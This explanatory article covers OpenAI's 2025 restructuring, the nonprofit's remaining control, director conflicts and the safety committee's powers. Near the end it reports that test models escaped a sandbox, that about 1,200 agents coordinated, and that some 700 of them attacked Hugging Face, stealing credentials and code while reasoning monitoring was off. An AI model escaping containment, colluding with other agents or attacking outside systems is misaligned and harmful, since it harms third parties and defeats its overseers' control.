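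The letter also moves away from the caution of OpenAI's early years. Altman recalled that many people around the company had once thought only a trusted few should have AI. In 2016 Sutskever had expected OpenAI to share less as it got closer to AGI, because of the danger. Altman now wanted to give everyone powerful tools, with broad limits on their use, and to "open source very capable models". He acknowledged that some people would misuse the tools but predicted, without offering evidence, that the good would outweigh the bad "by orders of magnitude".

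### What the announcement left unsettled

Toberoff called the decision a "transparent dodge", and Axios reported that he would press on with Musk's lawsuit. He had a point about the money. The announcement dealt with who would run the company, but investors would still own much of a business that had grown out of a charity, and their returns would no longer be capped. His criticism is less fair on control, since Musk had demanded in February that OpenAI stop the conversion as a condition for withdrawing his bid.

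Other critics doubted that the nonprofit's control would mean much. Obsolete asked what "control" involved in practice, and whether OpenAI might now owe investors $26.6 billion or more. thezvi called the control "nominal" in the title of *OpenAI Claims Nonprofit Will Retain Nominal Control*.

OpenAI could not settle these questions alone. It was still negotiating with Microsoft, and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had not approved the new plan. She said she would review it to make sure it fitted OpenAI's charitable purpose and that the nonprofit "retains appropriate control over the for-profit entity".

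## What the new structure means for OpenAI's safety mission

OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025, after the attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to object. The for-profit arm became OpenAI Group PBC, and the nonprofit above it took the name OpenAI Foundation. The terms appear in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The California memorandum is a signed agreement that neither side can end alone, and a court in San Francisco would settle any dispute.

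OpenAI argues that under the new structure, a charity that controls the company and owns a large part of it can keep the business to its mission and also pay for good works. When a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned California to intervene, OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accused them of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus. The charity's shareholding is easy to verify, but its control is harder to judge because it covers much less than it did in 2019.

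### Three versions of nonprofit control

A comparison in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) shows that the final deal falls between the 2019 structure and the December 2024 proposal.

| | 2019 structure | December 2024 proposal | Completed October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who manages the business | The nonprofit's board | The PBC's board | The PBC's board, which the nonprofit appoints |
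| Mission comes before profit | On all decisions | No | On safety and security decisions only |
| Nonprofit can stop a release | Yes | No | Yes, through its safety committee |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2% of the equity, plus all profit above the caps | Reportedly $30 billion, or 9–19% | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a warrant |

The nonprofit kept control, and its $130 billion stake was worth a third more than Musk had offered eight months earlier, though OpenAI's valuation had by then reached $500 billion. By the companies' figures, Microsoft received roughly 27%, worth about $135 billion. Employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. Capital Brief had reported in May that the nonprofit would be the largest shareholder, but it was the second-largest, slightly behind Microsoft.

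Its percentage has probably fallen since. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, which included the new money. If all of that money bought newly issued shares, the nonprofit's part became

26% × ($852 billion − $122 billion) ÷ $852 billion ≈ 22.3%,

or about $190 billion, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). The charity owned a smaller share of a more valuable company.

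The warrant entitles the nonprofit to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares. Not For Private Gain raised the concern that this rewards the nonprofit for favoring speed when the public might need caution. The target is not very demanding, since share price growth of about 17% a year would reach it in time. But the wider concern is fair, because the nonprofit can stop a release and now benefits financially when releases sell well.

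Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, thought the May plan was acceptable in principle, though he called the nonprofit's control "nominal". He called the final deal potentially the largest theft in history because the nonprofit had traded its claim on profits above the caps for about a quarter of the shares. Outsiders can't calculate how much the nonprofit lost, if anything, because OpenAI hasn't published the details of the old caps or the terms of the warrant.

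The nonprofit also lost its special claim on AGI, because Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology no longer exclude it. That exclusion had left the nonprofit free to decide that nobody should sell AGI, and Not For Private Gain called its end "a poignant loss". Microsoft will still lose access to OpenAI's confidential research methods when AGI is verified or in 2030, whichever comes first, according to Fortune (2025).

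### Hiring and firing the company's directors

The nonprofit holds special Class N shares, which give its board the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and the power to remove them. The PBC also needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission, sell major assets, or create most kinds of new shares that could vote for directors. These rights don't shrink when OpenAI sells ordinary shares to new investors.

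Other shareholders can remove directors too, by a two-thirds vote, though they can remove no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. They can't choose the replacements. If every ordinary share carries one vote and the nonprofit votes its 26% against a removal, the others need

66.7% ÷ 74% ≈ 90%

of the remaining votes. They could not get there without Microsoft. So this is a limited threat for now, but it grows as new share issues dilute the nonprofit's stake.

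A bigger weakness is that most of the people who can fire the PBC's directors are PBC directors themselves. In early September 2026, nine of the nonprofit's ten directors also sat on the company's board. To discipline that board, they would have to vote against themselves or their closest colleagues. Not For Private Gain pointed out that if such directors put the company first, the nonprofit's power would mainly protect them from large shareholders such as Microsoft. The Class N shares would then serve as a takeover defense, which was why the idea of special voting rights had come up after Musk's bid.

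Six of the ten also had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models. Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major OpenAI customer. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run banks that buy from OpenAI. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the deal's first year, added that Altman and D'Angelo personally owned shares in the chip company Cerebras when OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with it.

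The California agreement requires a majority of the PBC's directors to be independent, but it lets the PBC's board decide whether a director's outside interests compromise that independence. Directors on both boards must also take annual training in their separate duties from the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. OpenAI did not respond when CalMatters asked what would keep the nonprofit independent, according to KPBS (2025).

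The attorneys general are supposed to step in if the nonprofit's board fails. The nonprofit must give California at least 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, a change in the PBC's mission or a cut to its own Class N rights. This requirement only gives the state a warning, so an attorney general who objected would still have to take OpenAI to court.

A stock market listing could test these arrangements. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, reported that OpenAI had taken the first formal step toward one in June 2026 but had not decided on a date. Under the agreement, the nonprofit keeps its powers as long as it holds the Class N shares, and only its own board can give them up. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm publicly that those powers, and the safety committee's, would remain in place after a listing.

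### A duty that applies only to safety

Rose Chan Loui, a nonprofit law specialist at UCLA, and Not For Private Gain objected that a public benefit corporation (PBC) could weaken the mission's legal priority because its directors must balance the mission against shareholders' interests.

The October terms partly addressed this objection. On "safety and security issues", the PBC's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The rule is in the PBC's founding certificate, so the company can't quietly drop it. If tests suggested that a new model would help criminals break into computer networks, and a rival was about to release something similar, OpenAI's directors could not consider the revenue they would lose by waiting, though an ordinary PBC's directors could.

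On everything else, the directors go back to balancing the mission against profit. Not For Private Gain gave lobbying as an example of a decision where the two could conflict and the stricter rule might not apply. If OpenAI's directors were deciding whether to oppose a safety law, much would depend on whether they treated it as a safety question or a government relations question. Neither attorney general's document fully defines what counts as a safety question, and OpenAI has not publicly explained where it draws the line.

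Even where the duty applies, it governs what directors think about, which outsiders can't observe. A board that wanted to release a model for commercial reasons could record only the safety arguments for releasing it. Not For Private Gain therefore wanted the attorneys general to require written records made at the time of each major decision. In September 2026 the group rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with this duty, citing the year's security incidents. The incidents are evidence of poor safety work, but they don't show that any director put profit ahead of safety.

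*OpenAI Report Card* more broadly accuses OpenAI of dropping explicit references to safety from its mission during the restructuring. This may be true of the wording OpenAI uses in public, but the legal mission is the one in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation. The California agreement left that mission in place, and Jennings's office described it as including "safe development".

The attorneys general also had the PBC adopt the OpenAI Charter, the statement of principles that Franzen had searched for the words "open source" and "non-profit" for his article. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start helping any careful and well-intentioned project that comes close to building AGI first. Under the December plan, that promise would have lapsed by default. Not For Private Gain welcomed the promise's return but noted that it isn't in the PBC's certificate, so it doesn't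 legally bind the company.

### The Safety and Security Committee

A committee of the nonprofit's board has the most direct power. OpenAI made it an independent oversight body in 2024, chaired by Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The company's leaders were to brief it on safety tests before major releases, and it could delay a release until they had dealt with its concerns.

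Under the October terms, the committee stays inside the nonprofit and can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release" of a model, even when the company's own risk rules would allow the release. A contract between the nonprofit and the PBC gives the committee the right to approve the company's actions on safety. Kolter cannot sit on the PBC's board, but he can attend all its meetings and must receive everything its directors regularly receive.

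In an interview carried by Fortune (2025), Kolter said the committee dealt with "the entire swath of safety and security issues" that widely used AI raises, not just threats to human existence. The extent of its legal power is less clear, because OpenAI has not published the contract or the 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's role.

The committee could fail without anyone breaking the agreement. D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, the three other members OpenAI named in 2024, all also became members of the company's board. All the committee's members work part-time, overseeing a company with thousands of employees. Kolter testified at Musk's trial that the nonprofit had made its first full-time hires only a few months earlier. Not For Private Gain found that those hires were for grants and general operations, and it found no public sign that anyone worked full-time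 for the committee.

Under the California agreement, the PBC must give the nonprofit whatever staff and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge, and if the two disagree, the nonprofit's board decides. So if the committee has no staff, it is probably because the board has not insisted on any.

Taylor's testimony suggests why. Asked at trial whether the nonprofit employed AI safety researchers, he said it was a "grantmaking organization" and that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The question was about research, so he may not have meant to describe the committee. But the answer is odd, because he chairs a board whose main remaining power over the company concerns safety.

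### Murati's testimony

A committee that relies on briefings can only act on what the company's leaders tell it. In a recorded deposition played to the jury on 6 May 2026, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said Sam Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had decided a new model did not need to go before the deployment safety board (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered no, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*.

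The deployment safety board was an internal body that reviewed models before release. It was separate from the nonprofit's committee, and Murati left OpenAI in 2024, before the new structure, so the incident doesn't show that anyone has bypassed Kolter's committee. But if Murati is right, a chief executive could tell a senior colleague that a safety check was unnecessary when it wasn't, even when the nonprofit had more legal power over the company than it has now.

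Her complaint went beyond this incident. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* quoted her concern about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". Altman defended his honesty on the stand the following week (Fortune, 2026). The jury decided the case on timing and made no finding about the safety review.

Another witness, former OpenAI employee Rosie Campbell, testified about a second lapse, the use of GPT-4 in India before the internal board had reviewed it. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* called this one of the red flags that led the nonprofit's directors to fire Altman in 2023. Campbell conceded under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers that OpenAI's approach to safety was probably better than that of Musk's company, xAI.

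Musk's lawyers used the missed reviews to argue that the nonprofit had failed in its duty. Schizer, their expert on nonprofit law, said a board could not accept a chief executive releasing a model without a safety review and falsely claiming that none was needed. Piedmont Exedra made clear that he was answering a hypothetical question whose facts Musk's side still had to prove. The directors in 2023 did refuse to accept Altman's conduct, and most of those who voted to dismiss him lost their seats within days.

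### Two delays and one escape

On the day the restructuring closed, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. He overlooked the nonprofit board's removal of Altman in 2023, though the reversal of that decision arguably supports his argument.

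Kolter's testimony on 12 May 2026 was a better answer. He said the committee had formally asked for a model to be delayed twice, that its requests for more information had held up other models, and that the company had not pushed back. Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial live, also reported his estimate that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI. His account of the delays is good evidence that the committee does more than approve whatever it receives. But nobody has disclosed which models it delayed, for how long or why, or whether either of the two formally requested delays came after October 2025. The company may not have resisted because it respects the committee, or because the delays did it little harm.

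Two months later, a serious failure happened during testing, which a release veto doesn't cover. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that the models had escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the internet. About 1,200 AI agents had found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI. They stole internal credentials and copied private code.

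OpenAI's staff had warnings before the attack. On 27 June they linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later. The software OpenAI uses to monitor its models' reasoning was not running on these tests. After the attack, OpenAI took a week to realize that its own models were responsible.

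The committee's remit covers both the development and release of models, so it could have demanded changes to the testing. It is not known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. OpenAI has said only that the committee would oversee the investigation afterwards. The California attorney general's office is also investigating the incident, according to *OpenAI Report Card*.

OpenAI paused some training for two weeks that summer after the attack. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its next model, Astra, and would hold back development until it had the right safeguards (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). It restarted the largest paused training run on 28 August, under new security requirements.

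OpenAI deserves credit for these pauses because they slowed it down in a close race. They are weaker evidence of the nonprofit's control, because OpenAI attributed the Astra slowdown to its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for handling dangerous abilities. Not For Private Gain noted that OpenAI had not updated those rules since April 2025, so they did not cover the committee's power to stop a release. They also did not specify safeguards for a model at the critical level, which OpenAI had to work out while it was already developing Astra.

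### A second independent director

The October terms gave the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation a year to find a second director who would not sit on the PBC's board. On 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline, it appointed Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's alignment research until 2021 and had since advised the US government on testing advanced AI. He also joined the safety committee and attends the PBC's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

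*OpenAI Report Card* dismissed Christiano's appointment to OpenAI's board as the "bare minimum" and suggested it was a public relations move after the Hugging Face attack. The timing supports that suspicion, but a company looking only for good publicity would probably have picked someone less alarmed about AI. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the chance of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, while stressing that these were rough personal estimates.

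Christiano is the committee's second member with no duty to the company's shareholders, and he has technical knowledge that most of the directors lack. But he has one of eleven votes on the nonprofit's board, and the nine directors who also run the PBC can outvote him and Kolter.
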